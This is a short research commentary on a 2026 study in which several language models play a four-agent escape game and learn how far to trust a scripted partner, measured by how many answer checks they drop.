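*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes a game in which models had to learn about a partner from experience. Four agents try to escape a room by giving a password made of the answers to four puzzles. Each agent knows the answer to only one puzzle and can pay one coin to check another answer. An agent that volunteers a wrong password dies, and if nobody volunteers, a random agent dies. Three agents are copies of the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script that sets when its answers are right.

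Chen measures trust by how many fewer checks a model makes than a version of the same model that remembers nothing from earlier games. This controls for how much each model checks by habit. When D was always right, checks per game fell from 2.80 to 0.42 for GPT-5.1 and from 4.86 to 1.33 for Claude Opus 4.6, but only from 6.16 to 5.69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Constant checking did not keep Flash safe, since 99% of its deaths in games where D sometimes failed happened because nobody volunteered.

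Trust is a more natural explanation for the fall in checks than giving up on D, because the agents can't escape without an answer to D's puzzle. But Chen did not calculate the best number of checks, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.1's fall of 85% was exactly right or reckless, or whether Opus's smaller fall of 73% was better. Chu and Huang's unnecessary tests show that a model may also run a check that doesn't affect its decision.

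Chen also reports that two failures close together caused more lasting suspicion than two spread apart. After D failed in games 1 and 2, Opus aimed 53% of its checks at D, compared with 37% when the failures were in games 1 and 5. Timing could explain more than half of this gap, because the averages cover all nine games in which D was right, and with the spread failures, three of those games came before the second failure. If Opus had acted in those three games as it did after a single failure, and in the other six as it did after the clustered failures, its share with spread failures would have been about 43%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose share was 57% with clustered failures and 24% with spread ones, timing would explain only about a third of the gap.

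A researcher could calculate the best number of checks in Chen's game by fixing the probability that D fails and telling the models what it is. The models would then no longer have to estimate D's reliability, which is the part of the problem that Chu and Huang's benchmark leaves out.
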